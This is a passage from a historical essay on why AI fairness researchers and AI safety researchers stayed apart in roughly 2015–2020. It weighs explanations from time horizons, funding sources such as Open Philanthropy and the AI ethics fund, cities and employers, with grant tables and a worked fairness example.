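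Baum's explanation of presentists also fits fairness researchers badly. He describes presentists as starting with an interest in a kind of AI and then moving on to its effects on society, but Barocas and Selbst started with discrimination law and moved on to data mining. A law professor also had no obvious reason to fear for the respectability of computer science, though Hardt and Dwork, as computer scientists, might have. Baum's article cites Crawford's piece and ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, but no research papers from the FAT/ML circle. Baum probably explained quite well why mainstream machine-learning researchers kept away from AI safety, but that gap is different from the one between safety and fairness.

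As a remedy, Baum proposed dividing the field instead into "societalists", who would develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who would develop it for its own sake. Crawford and Bostrom would then be on the same side. To show how this might sound, Baum rewrote a passage of Crawford's article, naming scientific triumphalism rather than fear of superintelligence as the distraction from AI's real problems.

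Baum recommended leading with near-term issues, since AI researchers and governments already cared about them, and hoped that some of the people this attracted would later take an interest in long-term issues. A fairness researcher could reasonably have read this as a plan to use near-term issues to recruit people for long-term work.

### Seemingly separate communities

*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019), a two-page comment published that January in the new journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*, described "two seemingly separate communities of researchers", one concerned with immediate challenges such as privacy and algorithmic bias, and the other with less certain ones such as AI with broad superhuman abilities. Both writers worked in Cambridge, ÓhÉigeartaigh as executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Cave at the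 Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh called it a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. They argued that people concerned with the long term should follow present debates, because today's policies, research directions and collaborations could shape what happens later. They also argued that the long-term side's forecasting and contingency planning could be useful to people concerned with the present.

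All of that could be true and the communities could still be entirely separate, because links between two problems don't put the people who study them in touch with each other. "Seemingly" is therefore ambiguous here. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh had good arguments that the issues were connected, but those arguments are not evidence of contact between the researchers.

A month later, four legal scholars at UCLA, outside the institutes that study catastrophic risk, gave a similar description. *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (Parson, Re and colleagues, 2019) sorted commentary on AI into two clusters, "mainly distinguished by the immediacy of the concerns they address". The larger one examined current or imminent uses of AI, including biased algorithms, and the smaller one examined existential risk. The abstract separated the clusters by the expected scale of the impacts as well as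 by time.

Some observers saw a wide and neglected gap between problems like biased hiring tools and superintelligence. For example, AI might come to coordinate economic activity on a larger scale than any company does now, or take over parts of government, while remaining under human control. *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, an undated University of Cambridge text with references up to 2020, makes a similar case for studying the next 5 to 15 years. According to the text, near-term work tends to react to mistakes that have already made the news, and long-term work is often too abstract to guide decisions today.

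Parson and colleagues also attributed the gap to researchers approaching AI through their existing interests, skills and disciplines, like the blind men in the fable who each feel one part of an elephant. This is the separate-origins explanation, although they had just described the clusters in terms of time. The two explanations are compatible because a researcher's discipline can determine which time frame they study, as when a liability or employment lawyer needs a system that somebody can already sue over.

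The same article suggests why the clusters might have resented each other. Existential risk dominated popular coverage, so researchers with more immediate concerns struggled at first to get as much attention. Baum saw nearly the reverse in policy circles, where near-term issues were better received. At a series of White House events in 2016, many speakers wanted to prioritize short-term concerns. Each side could therefore have thought the other was winning, depending on which audience it looked at.

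### Taking "near-term" and "long-term" apart

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) gave the most careful analysis in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, a paper for a February 2020 conference on AI, ethics and society. Prunkl worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Whittlestone at the Leverhulme Centre. They accepted that researchers had very different priorities but argued that "near-term" and "long-term" described those priorities badly.

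They started with how people used the terms "near-term" and "long-term". A 2017 career guide by Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by when they occur, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by what AI can do, as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced. A problem can fit both definitions if society is grappling with it today and it will get much worse as AI improves.

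Prunkl and Whittlestone drew four dimensions from definitions like these, each a matter of degree. To distinguish the first two, they asked whether injustices that current algorithms perpetuate might have very long-lasting, even irreversible, effects on inequality. Their example can also be placed on the other two dimensions.

| Dimension | "Near-term" end | "Long-term" end | Lasting inequality from today's algorithms |
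|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current systems | Much more advanced systems | Near-term |
| Impacts | Immediate effects | Effects far in the future | Long-term |
| Certainty | Well-understood problems | Speculative problems | Mixed: researchers can measure present bias, but not its effects in 50 years |
| Extremity | Problems of any size | Mainly very large ones | Possibly long-term, if the damage is widespread and permanent |

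Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that labelling research "near-term" or "long-term" was a real problem because it led people to neglect the lasting effects of near-term technology. Suppose a court uses a risk score that leads to longer sentences in one neighbourhood. People lose jobs because of the sentences, the lost income affects their children's schooling, and the children's own records later help to train the next risk score. The harm could last for generations, but someone sorting research into two categories would probably file this under "near-term" because the software is ordinary, and then nobody would study its lasting effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone also had a professional interest in the point, since their own research was mostly on the longer-term effects of fairly near-term technology.

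The labels also obscured what people disagreed about. Etzioni had disputed Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten humanity, citing a survey in which few experts expected such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone read the dispute as one about how important the risk was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet, questions that an argument about dates could not settle.

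Only the first two dimensions are about time. Prunkl and Whittlestone treated certainty and extremity as motives, and thought that the tension between them was "perhaps a central driver" of the divide. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why. Problem A will certainly harm 10 million people. Problem B has a 1 per cent chance of harming 8 billion. If every harmed person counts the same, the expected numbers are

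A: 1 × 10 million = 10 million

B: 0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million.

Two people can agree on every date and still choose different problems. Someone who goes by expected harm will work on B, while someone who wants to understand a problem before spending a career on it will work on A and question the basis for the 1 per cent estimate. If B moves from 2080 to 2030 and its probability stays the same, neither has a reason to switch. Dates matter indirectly, because nearer problems are usually easier to study and people who expect fast progress think they have less time to prepare.

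People also disagreed on moral questions. Some think we owe more to people alive now than to future generations. Others think the worst-off come first, and Prunkl and Whittlestone noted that someone with this view would probably choose to work on global fairness or social justice, whatever they thought about certainty and extremity. This priority fits the fairness community better than anything in Baum's account of presentists, because it doesn't assume that fairness researchers were cautious empiricists or lacked interest in the future. They may have wanted to help the people whom institutions treated worst.

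One part of the paper suggests that time horizon explains more of the gap than its main argument implies. Prunkl and Whittlestone drew a chart with AI capabilities on one axis and the timing of impacts on the other. They placed AI Now, from the fairness side, at current systems and immediate effects. They placed Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI mostly at long-term effects, but across the whole range of capabilities. On this chart, the two organisations overlapped in the systems they studied and differed in how far ahead they looked. The placements were impressions of two organisations, not measurements, but they mean that the difference in time horizon can't be dismissed as a confusion of words.

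Some people working on AI ethics welcomed the paper. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) called it "much needed" in March, before the worst of the open disputes.

### An "alleged gulf"

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, went furthest in doubting the divide. They posted the paper in January 2021, just outside the period, so it deserves slightly less weight. In the abstract, they refer to an "alleged gulf" between near-term and long-term researchers, but they end the published version by accepting that the field was fragmenting. They questioned how deep the disagreements went. In their own summary, reprinted in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), they say that real disagreements existed but did not "neatly fall into a clear 'near-term' and 'long-term' camp".

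Stix and Maas sorted the possible disagreements into three kinds. Some were about evidence, such as whether the failures of present systems are small-scale previews of what more powerful ones will do. Others were about values. The third kind, which they thought most relevant, concerned the practical questions of whether today's problems have lasting consequences and whether policies written now would still be useful once the technology had changed. They doubted that many people were firmly committed to waiting until we know what advanced AI looks like. This was a guess, as they had not interviewed or surveyed anyone, and they presented their map of the disagreements as a first sketch.

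Stix and Maas took their proposal from constitutional law, where an "incompletely theorized agreement" lets people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. One researcher may want laboratories to be careful about publishing a language model because criminals could misuse it, and another because the habit will matter when models are more dangerous. Both can support the same publication rule. Stix and Maas pointed out that campaigners on military AI had already worked this way for years, in a coalition that included the Future of Life Institute. So people with different time horizons could cooperate when they had a common goal. The coalition is weaker evidence about the fairness community, since autonomous weapons were not that community's main subject.

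The paper's most useful idea for explaining the separation is that a perceived division can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Once people believe there are two camps, newcomers pick one and everybody competes for the same policymakers. Stix and Maas compared this with nanotechnology in the early 2000s, when a public debate between two scientists left people with a lasting caricature of the whole field. Baum had also used nanotechnology as a parallel. This could keep communities apart, but it can't have separated them in the first place, because there had to be some division already for people to perceive.

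### The missing view from the fairness side

These writers were a small group, and the later ones cited the earlier ones. Baum, both Cambridge directors, Prunkl, Whittlestone and Maas, who was at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, all worked at or near institutes concerned with catastrophic or long-term risk. Only Stix, at Eindhoven, did not. All of them largely agreed that the two sides should cooperate. They knew the long-term side first-hand but knew the other side mainly through its publications, some of which were newspaper articles.

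Fairness researchers seem to have written no comparable analysis in these years. The closest is "Know Thy Futurist", an October 2017 Boston Review essay by Cathy O'Neil, who had spoken at the first FAT/ML workshop. O'Neil sorted futurists by whether they believed in a "singularity", a moment when runaway technical progress transforms existence, and by whether they were worried. O'Neil put LessWrong and the effective altruists in the group that believed and worried, and found them sympathetic but "woefully simplistic regarding current human problems". O'Neil's own group did not believe in a singularity but worried about hiring tests and crime-risk scores.

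Time plays little part in this scheme. O'Neil explained the groups by their money, gender, race and influence, and admitted that this was unscientific. Five days later, *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017), a post on Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with rationalists, objected that O'Neil never really argued about the future. That was a fair complaint about an essay on futurism, but it doesn't show that the social explanation was wrong, since people's backgrounds may well affect which arguments they find worth considering.

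Ryan Calo, a law scholar who had written with Crawford, argued in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017) that the strongest reason not to dwell on an AI apocalypse was the opportunity cost, and borrowed Barocas's phrase "AI Policy Winter" for the danger. Calo also thought it unlikely, at any date, that a machine would be primitive enough to pursue paperclips single-mindedly and yet advanced enough to outwit all of humanity. This disagreement about the threat model explains why Calo ranked the problems differently, but not why the two groups had so little contact.

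People at long-term institutes may have written more about the gap because they wanted AI researchers and governments to take them seriously, and the distance from the fairness community made that harder. Fairness researchers had a growing conference and plenty of urgent cases, and may not have thought the gap needed explaining. This is speculation, and fairness researchers could have discussed the gap in talks or online without publishing a paper about it.

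### How much time horizon explains

Observers used time horizons to explain the gap as early as 2016, and fairness researchers also used the vocabulary of time horizons. The first AI Now report, which Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh cite, had "in the Near-Term" in its subtitle.

But the split between short-term and long-term concerns is a weak explanation for how the communities started apart. Observers who looked closely also found differences in moral priorities, standards of evidence, and disciplines behind it. The dates were often closer than the labels imply. When Open Philanthropy took up AI safety in 2016, it was considering the next 20 years, which fell within even Etzioni's limit of 25. The Puerto Rico agenda had also left out discrimination, even though it listed many other short-term problems.

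*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* offers a rough test of whether different time horizons kept the communities apart, because it described its problems in terms of present technology. If time horizons were the main obstacle, the paper should have removed much of it. Baum reports an August 2016 interview in which Dario Amodei said that these problems mattered for both near-term and long-term AI, so the distinction was unnecessary. Amodei also said that people from both camps had praised the paper. This praise doesn't show that the camps collaborated, and since the "presentist" camp covered most of machine learning, it may not have come from anyone who studied fairness.

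Time horizon works better as an explanation of why the communities stayed apart. The labels "near-term" and "long-term" were easy to remember, and each side could use them to decide, without reading much, that the other was working on something else. A fairness researcher who knew only that safety researchers worried about superintelligence had little reason to open a paper about office-cleaning robots, even one that cited *Fairness Through Awareness*.

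## Who paid for each field

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for AI research. In its call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), the institute promised priority to projects that would keep AI beneficial even if it came to "greatly supersede current capabilities". A rule like this could keep researchers apart even when their work was similar.

### The main grants

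*Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef 2015) announced the gift on the institute's website. Most of the other large safety grants of the period came from Open Philanthropy, which often published its reasons along with the amount. The table draws on its grant pages, such as *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) and *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. The last entry comes from *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*, published by Good Ventures, a foundation that helped create Open Philanthropy. The largest announced sum for fairness was the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, which Omidyar Network (2017), one of its donors, presented that January.

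| Date | Field | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Safety | Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million |
| 2015 | Safety | Open Philanthropy | Future of Life Institute, for the same research programme | $1.19 million |
| August 2016 | Safety | Open Philanthropy | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.56 million over five years |
| January 2017 | Fairness and ethics | Reid Hoffman, Omidyar Network and three others | Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | $27 million |
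| March 2017 | Safety | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| March 2017 | Safety | Open Philanthropy | Future of Humanity Institute | $2.0 million |
| July 2017 | Fairness and ethics | Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab | $5.9 million |
| July 2017 | Fairness and ethics | Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | Seven other groups, including FAT/ML | $1.7 million |
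| October 2017 | Safety | Open Philanthropy | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $3.75 million over three years |
| 2018 | Safety | Open Philanthropy | Seven doctoral students | about $1.25 million over five years |
| February 2019 | Safety | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $2.65 million over two years |
| 2019 | Safety | Open Philanthropy | Eight doctoral students | about $2.33 million over five years |
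| November 2019 | Safety | Good Ventures | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $200,000 over two years |

By the end of 2017, the safety grants in the table came to about $52 million. OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, accounted for $30 million of this, though Open Philanthropy wrote that most of the laboratory's work went into advancing the state of the art in AI. Without OpenAI, the safety total is about $22 million, somewhat less than the $27 million that donors had pledged to the ethics fund. The table leaves out smaller grants on both sides, so the exact gap is not meaningful, but funding in 2017 was clearly not limited to safety research.

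Corporate money is harder to trace because companies rarely published their gifts and the reasons for them the way Open Philanthropy did. Microsoft was an early backer of Data & Society, a New York institute that studies the social effects of data and automation. Companies also gave support by paying salaries. Crawford worked at Microsoft, and AI Now's other founder, Meredith Whittaker, worked at Google.

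The ethics fund tried to keep some distance from industry. Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* argued that basing the fund at two universities could bring together voices that "industry-driven" efforts might not. But Hoffman, one of the two largest donors, had founded LinkedIn, which Microsoft had bought for $26 billion, as GeekWire noted at the launch. By July 2017 he was on Microsoft's board.

### How a call for proposals could sort researchers

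The Future of Life Institute's 2015 call for grant proposals was open to any project focused on making AI more robust or beneficial, so it did not exclude fairness research. Priority went to projects that addressed advanced future AI directly, or near-term problems whose solutions were likely to be important first steps towards solving long-term ones.

Suppose a computer scientist and a lawyer had proposed to test hiring software for racial bias. Their project would have been eligible for funding, and to compete for priority they could have argued that software trained on prejudiced decisions has learned the wrong objective, and that future systems might make the same mistake on a larger scale. But if they cared mainly about people looking for work in 2015, they would have had to present their research as preparation for those future systems instead.

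Lawyers also had less money to compete for than computer scientists did. The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2015) reported that most of Musk's gift would go to technical research. The institute that received it expected to spend about half of the first $6 million on computer science and 15 per cent, or roughly $900,000, on law, ethics and economics together.

The call also said that the institute wanted to support work that would otherwise go undone. It therefore expected that good candidates for its grants would generally be bad candidates for funding from the National Science Foundation, the American military's research agency DARPA, or corporate research budgets, and vice versa. Fairness researchers with conventional projects in computer science or law might reasonably have concluded they should apply elsewhere. In practice, the division between these funders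 was loose. When Open Philanthropy looked at Stuart Russell's funding in 2016, it listed about $340,000 from the institute and $280,000 from DARPA, and Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation.

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 call for AI safety research proposals attracted nearly 300 applicants. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* announced 37 winning teams and about $7 million in awards, although its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later put the total at $6.5 million. Nick Bostrom received $1.5 million for a policy research centre. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) described this as a grant of £1 million for the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

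In its announcement, the institute highlighted projects on learning human preferences, superintelligent systems, the economic effects of AI, autonomous weapons and AI policy. It also mentioned Manuela Veloso's project on making AI systems explain their decisions, a goal close to the "transparency" in FAT/ML's name. None of the highlighted projects was about discrimination. Baum, who later proposed reconciling presentists and futurists, won a grant to model how people might build superintelligence.

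One winning project suggests that the priority rule could affect how researchers described their work. Peter Asaro proposed to study who is liable when autonomous systems cause harm. His summary for general readers mentions shopping assistants and self-driving cars. The technical abstract adds that such systems may "supersede current capabilities", almost the same phrase the institute used. Asaro may have been interested in future systems anyway, but any applicant who read the call had a reason to mention them.

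Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the programme because it thought there were more good proposals than Musk's money could cover. It later concluded that the call for proposals had prompted AI researchers in adjacent fields to consider what they might do on safety. So the money seems to have brought new people into the field as well as supporting those already in it.

### Open Philanthropy's reasoning

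In 2015, Open Philanthropy had not yet looked closely at AI's social effects. Its *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published that year, discusses loss of control over advanced systems and their use as weapons or for social control. It lists unemployment caused by technology among the concerns that the foundation had "not examined closely". The foundation did see some overlap between long-term and short-term problems, and said that research might help with problems such as surveillance, autonomous weapons and unemployment even if it failed to affect the distant future.

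The next year the foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, made the full case for AI as a priority. Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post with the same title as the earlier page, applied the foundation's three criteria for choosing a cause:

- **Importance** depends on how many people a problem affects and how deeply. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more, and thought that an accident or deliberate misuse could then cause a global catastrophe.
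- **Neglectedness** depends on how much work others are already doing. Karnofsky found only a few organisations focused on reducing the risks, and no other private funder as large as Musk.
- **Tractability** depends on whether money can achieve anything. This had been Karnofsky's biggest doubt, since research done today might be useless for a technology that was decades away. Conversations about open technical problems had persuaded him that some of it could help.

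Because Karnofsky judged by expected harm, the first criterion favoured extreme outcomes even when they were unlikely. He thought the stakes of transformative AI were high enough to make it more important than the American policy issues the foundation had considered, even if it had only a 10 per cent chance of mattering within 20 years.

Karnofsky then sorted the risks into misuse, accidents and "other risks", which would come from the widespread use of AI rather than from a particular event. Karnofsky's example was automation, which might worsen many people's job prospects and greatly increase inequality. Karnofsky was less likely to focus on such harms for three reasons. They would probably develop gradually, leaving time to respond. They were less extreme, and so less likely to amount to a global catastrophe. They were also somewhat less neglected. Karnofsky called this ranking tentative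 and wrote that it could easily change.

This passage is about jobs and inequality, so it is not evidence that Karnofsky considered fairness research and rejected it. The text of the post never mentions discrimination, bias or fairness.

The three reasons apply unevenly to discrimination. A gradual harm leaves time to respond only if somebody notices it, and patients were unlikely to notice the bias in the health software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Neglect might even have been a reason to fund fairness research in 2016, when the field was small and the ethics fund did not yet exist. Open Philanthropy's survey of existing work covered risks from advanced AI, so it could not show whether discrimination was neglected. But the second reason would probably have been enough on its own, because an unfair hiring tool can harm a great many people without coming near a global catastrophe.

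Karnofsky also disagreed with fairness researchers about AI's present risks. While arguing that regulation would be premature, he wrote that AI systems "currently pose few risks and do significant good". Researchers studying COMPAS would have disputed the claim about risks, whatever they thought about the long term. The funding explanation therefore overlaps with the threat-model explanation, because Open Philanthropy chose grants according to a view of what was dangerous, and its money made that view more influential in the field.

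The foundation's advisers came from a small circle too. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) named Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt as the advisers he had spoken with most about when transformative AI might arrive. He described them as close friends he had met through effective altruism and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and warned that they were not a representative sample of researchers. All three co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Amodei had helped Open Philanthropy review applications to the Future of Life Institute in 2015.

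Karnofsky acknowledged that this could produce an echo chamber when he listed the risks of the decision. To test its thinking, the foundation asked 35 AI and machine-learning researchers for conversations, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and spoke to 25. This was a reasonable way to check the technical arguments, but it was unlikely to reach the lawyers and sociologists who made up much of the fairness community.

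The OpenAI grant involved the closest personal ties. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers and advisers to the foundation, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The grant also gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board and joint oversight of its safety and governance work. Some critics later objected to safety money buying influence. The foundation wrote that it expected more benefit from the partnership than from the money itself, and it thought OpenAI might become extraordinarily important if transformative AI came soon. A fairness group that wanted to study hospitals or courts could not have offered anything comparable, because it was not trying to build such AI.

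### What the ethics fund paid for

The donors to the ethics fund started from current uses of AI, and their launch announcement mentioned its effects on the news people see, the loans they qualify for and the jobs they do. Hoffman and Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, each committed $10 million. The Knight Foundation committed $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta committed $1 million each. The donors wanted social scientists, philosophers, faith leaders and lawyers to help shape AI alongside engineers. Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, said that stopping machines from amplifying human biases was one of the most critical challenges.

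The fund gave out its first $7.6 million in July 2017. Berkman Klein Center's *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund Commits $7.6 Million* lists three main subjects for the $5.9 million that went to Harvard and MIT: media and the quality of information, social and criminal justice, and autonomous vehicles. The remaining $1.7 million went to seven smaller groups, averaging about $240,000 each. According to Omidyar Network (2017), AI Now would study bias, data collection and healthcare, and Data & Society would study the hidden human labour in "intelligent" systems. Other money went to groups in Hong Kong, Rio de Janeiro and Brussels.

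FAT/ML was to use its share to host a research conference on technical ways to ensure fairness, accountability and transparency. The first FAT* conference opened seven months later, so the grant probably helped pay for it.

The fund's launch announcement, its answers to common questions and the July announcement do not discuss superintelligence, existential risk or the control of far more capable AI systems. Jonathan Zittrain, co-founder of the Berkman Klein Center, came closest when he worried that AI was moving "reasoning and judgment away from people". He was talking about decisions that software was already making, though a safety researcher might have shared his worry.

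The fund did not criticise long-term research either. The Knight Foundation's list of other initiatives that had made important contributions included AI Now, Data & Society and the Partnership on AI, but not MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute or the Future of Life Institute. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence is on both that list and Open Philanthropy's 2015 list of organisations working on AI risks. The Knight Foundation did not try to name everyone, so the omissions are only weak evidence that the fund's organisers were unaware of the safety institutes or uninterested in them.

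The fund's organisers also had no plans for an open call, though they welcomed discussions with any institution doing relevant research. Researchers they did not already know therefore had less chance of support than under the Future of Life Institute's open competition.

### Whether the money came first

The large grants came too late to explain why the communities started out separate. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reported Musk's gift on 15 January, about five weeks after the first FAT/ML workshop. By then MIRI was more than 14 years old and the Future of Humanity Institute nearly 10. Open Philanthropy made the launch of the Berkeley center possible, but the center opened in 2016, when the communities were already separate.

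Smaller gifts had supported the safety community from much earlier. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly history by Campos and Schiff written after 2020, traces the community's beginnings to a small group of private donors and names the investor Peter Thiel as MIRI's lead donor. Sources from the time confirm that the field was small and depended on gifts. Open Philanthropy reported that MIRI raised $1,237,557 in 2014 and that the Future of Humanity Institute had a budget of about £700,000 in 2013. It also described Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as a major MIRI donor who later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute.

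These early donors somewhat strengthen the funding explanation. They allowed MIRI to exist outside a university, and Tallinn helped create new institutes as well as paying for an old one. The first fairness researchers needed such donors less, because they could write papers in their existing jobs and hold a workshop at an established conference. The two communities therefore depended on different kinds of money from the start. But the early safety donors supported people who already cared about superintelligent machines, and there is no sign that they drew anyone away from research on discrimination.

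Funding is a better explanation for the separation after 2015. Both groups of funders were trying to build fields, and a new field needs its own centres, students and meetings. Open Philanthropy hoped the Berkeley centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build a career in it. It also planned one or two gatherings a year for the doctoral students it supported. The ethics fund paid for fellowships at Harvard and MIT and for FAT/ML's conference. Even if neither funder discouraged contact, a student who joined one of these networks could find colleagues and advisers there and had less reason to look for them in the other.

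### Donors and researchers who crossed over

Hoffman is the clearest example of a donor to both sides. OpenAI's launch announcement in December 2015 named him among its funders, along with Musk and Thiel, and Karnofsky reported that those funders had committed $1 billion in total. Thirteen months later Hoffman committed $10 million to the ethics fund. Money given to OpenAI only partly supported safety research, since the laboratory was mainly trying to advance AI. Still, Hoffman saw no conflict between funding a laboratory that wanted to build safe general AI and funding research on bias in criminal justice.

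The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where Cave and Whittlestone worked, also connected the two sides. One of the ethics fund's seven smaller grants went to the centre for work on interpretability, or how people can understand a system's decisions. The fund wanted technical and legal researchers to collaborate on this because new European data protection rules were about to take effect. Safety researchers also wanted to understand complicated models. Meanwhile, the Leverhulme Trust, the centre's namesake charity, was giving Russell about $1.5 million over ten years.

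Crossing over was easiest for students. In 2019 Open Philanthropy chose eight doctoral fellows from more than 175 applicants, partly for their interest in making AI's "long-term, large-scale impacts" a central focus of their research. At least four of the eight had some connection to fairness research or its concerns:

- Julius Adebayo at MIT worked on bias and fairness, as well as privacy and robustness.
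- Lydia Liu at Berkeley studied the long-term social effects of machine learning. One of Liu's two advisers was Moritz Hardt, who had organised the first FAT/ML workshop with Barocas. Liu also held a Microsoft fellowship.
- Smitha Milli at Berkeley worked on making systems "value-aligned", a central aim of AI safety. Milli's advisers were Hardt and Anca Dragan, one of the researchers named in the grant that launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI.
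- Pratyusha Kalluri at Stanford hoped that work on interpretability could help bring about a "more radical and equitable AI future". One of Kalluri's advisers, Stefano Ermon, had won a Future of Life Institute grant in 2015.

The awards were modest, about $290,000 per student over five years, and came at the end of the period. But they show that Open Philanthropy's rule selected people more by the purpose of their work than by its subject. A student working on fairness could still be a good candidate if the work had a long-term aim. The rule was a bigger obstacle for researchers who wanted to help people already facing unfair decisions and did not want to justify that work by its effect on the distant future.

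## Cities, employers and shared meetings

Berkeley employed a founder of FAT/ML and also had a centre for AI safety, and two of the doctoral students whom Open Philanthropy funded in 2019 worked there. Berkeley therefore does not fit well with one version of the network explanation, in which a Bay Area network worried about superintelligence while a network in New York and Cambridge worried about discrimination. Cambridge does not fit well either, because Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Cambridge, England, both had institutes concerned with existential risk.

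### Where the institutions were

| Place | Fairness community | AI safety community |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Data & Society; Microsoft Research's New York laboratory; New York University's Information Law Institute; AI Now | No major institute |
| San Francisco Bay Area | Researchers at Google and Berkeley | MIRI; Center for Human-Compatible AI; OpenAI; Open Philanthropy |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts | Berkman Klein Center at Harvard; MIT Media Lab | Future of Life Institute |
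| Washington | Upturn, the firm of David Robinson and Harlan Yu | Center for Security and Emerging Technology |
| Oxford | Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute | Future of Humanity Institute |
| Cambridge, England | Part of the Leverhulme Centre's work | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk; part of the Leverhulme Centre's work |

New York fits the simple picture best. Crawford worked at Microsoft Research there and was a fellow of the Information Law Institute. In July 2016 Crawford and Whittaker ran the AI Now symposium at New York University, and it grew into an institute there. The day before, someone at Data & Society sent colleagues a message, *Artificial Intelligence Now* (2016), offering tickets and promising panels with many members of the organisation's own network. Selbst and Barocas edited the *AI Now 2017 Report* by Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues (2017). These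 people clearly knew each other well. The Bay Area safety organisations were at least as close, since Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers.

The Future of Life Institute does not fit this pattern. The biographies for its first conference, *The Future of AI* (2015), list co-founder Max Tegmark as a physicist at MIT, Viktoriya Krakovna as a doctoral student at Harvard and Meia Chita-Tegmark as a researcher at Boston University. The institute also had some influence in local politics. Its *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) describes an MIT conference on nuclear weapons where the mayor of Cambridge announced that the city would divest its $1 billion pension fund from companies that made the weapons.

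By then Crawford had a visiting post at MIT too, according to the institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017), a set of biographies for a later conference. From 2017 the ethics fund also paid for work at Harvard and MIT. Cambridge, Massachusetts, should have been an easy place for the two communities to meet if distance were the main obstacle, but the conference that brought Tegmark and Crawford together was in California.

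The simple picture also leaves out fairness research in the Bay Area, which is as old as the field's technical work. In 2011, *Fairness Through Awareness* listed Silicon Valley addresses for three of its five authors, including Dwork and Hardt. MIRI, then under an earlier name, was also in the Bay Area. Geography is therefore a poor explanation for why the communities started apart. It explains their later separation somewhat better, at least in New York, where a newcomer could meet most of the local fairness researchers without coming across a safety institute.

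### Two papers from Google

Employers provide a better test than cities, because colleagues can talk without travelling to a conference. In June 2016 Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with four co-authors. That October Moritz Hardt, also at Google Brain, published *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* with Eric Price and Nathan Srebro. The method in that paper became one of the best known in fairness research.

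Hardt, Price and Srebro start with a score that somebody has already built and change how a decision maker uses it. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups would repay a loan, and a single cut-off score approves 80 of them in group A but only 60 in group B. The bank can set a different cut-off for each group until

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b),

where Ŷ = 1 means that the bank approves the loan, Y = 1 means that the person would repay it, and A is the group. Good borrowers then have the same chance in both groups, as Nancy Cole had wanted for job and college applicants in 1973. If the score predicts repayment poorly for group B, the bank will either make more bad loans or refuse more good ones. It therefore has a reason to collect better data.

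Both papers came from the same group at the same company, four months apart, and both addressed machine-learning researchers. There is little sign that the two teams worked together. Amodei and colleagues thanked 29 people for feedback or discussion, including several at Google, Toby Ord at Oxford and Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy. They did not thank Hardt, although they cited *Fairness Through Awareness*. Acknowledgements miss casual conversations, and Hardt's new paper was not out yet, but the safety team apparently did not discuss its ideas with him.

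Indifference probably doesn't explain the lack of contact. In August 2016 Ariel Conn, who ran the Future of Life Institute's online communications, arranged a recorded interview in which Baum questioned Amodei. In Conn's *Transcript* (2016), Amodei traces an interest in safety to speech recognisers that did very well on unaccented American speakers but failed badly on accents. Amodei's concern grew at Google, whose photo software had labelled people of colour as gorillas. Amodei blamed both the classifier and its training data, and said the software had no way to detect that the label was offensive. One of the fairness community's standard examples had therefore helped to persuade a leading safety researcher that safety mattered. But Amodei treated it mainly as a case of unpredictable failure, and went on to give robots and self-driving cars as examples.

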